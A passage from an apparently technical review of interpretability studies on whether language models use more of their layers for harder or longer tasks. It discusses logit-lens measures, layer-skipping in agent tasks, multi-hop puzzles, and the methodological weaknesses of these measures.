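Reasoning training made no difference in Qwen 3 either. This may be because a model that writes out its reasoning can write down an intermediate result and start again from the first layer, so a harder problem needs more tokens but not necessarily more layers per token. Depth may matter more when the model can't write out its reasoning. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) reports that GSM8K accuracy under this restriction rose from 23.1% in Qwen-2.5-7B to 39.9% in Qwen-2.5-32B, but the larger model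 is wider as well as deeper, and the paper calls the trend only suggestive.

The measures are not very reliable, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge. Measured with the logit lens, one of their small models had an effective depth of 75% on everyday text and 7% on grade-school mathematics. They conclude that a task's difficulty doesn't affect effective depth, though their results leave some room for doubt. Measured by cosine similarity, the switch came one to four layers later on competition mathematics than on everyday text in seven of the twelve models, and at the same layer in the other five. However, the logit lens showed no such trend, and the tasks differ in more than difficulty.

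Cui and Luo also repeated the layer-skipping test throughout long agent tasks. In the first turn, skipping a layer had mostly local effects. By the fourth, the effects reached many more layers, including deep ones. They interpret this as the model using more depth as the task grows more complex. But each turn adds text, and their score takes the maximum over all token positions. A maximum over more tokens tends to be larger even if the effect on a typical token stays the same. Comparing turns on equal numbers of tokens would settle whether the added text explains the increase.

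Curth and colleagues controlled difficulty better. Their family puzzles need between two and ten hops, and the answer is always a single token, so the model can't spread the work over a written solution. They argue that earlier studies missed differences by averaging over many tokens. This criticism applies to Hu and colleagues, but the depth score of Csordás and colleagues starts from a maximum over tokens, so averaging over layers is more likely the problem there.

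One experiment traced information through the network by changing one relationship in a story and then restoring the original representation of one token at one layer. In pretrained models, information about the changed word moved to other tokens at earlier layers when the story was longer. So the models seem to use more layers for longer stories by starting sooner. A depth score that rises only when later layers matter more would miss this, and could even fall.

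The pattern became clearer when Curth and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of GPT-2 and Pythia models. The right answer then emerged later in the network for harder puzzles, especially in the larger models. These models also combined relationships as they came up in the story, before the question. But they did worse on puzzles with 11 to 15 hops, while models with only small changes to their attention weights did well. Curth's team suspect that a model that has learned to use all its layers for ten hops has none left for more.
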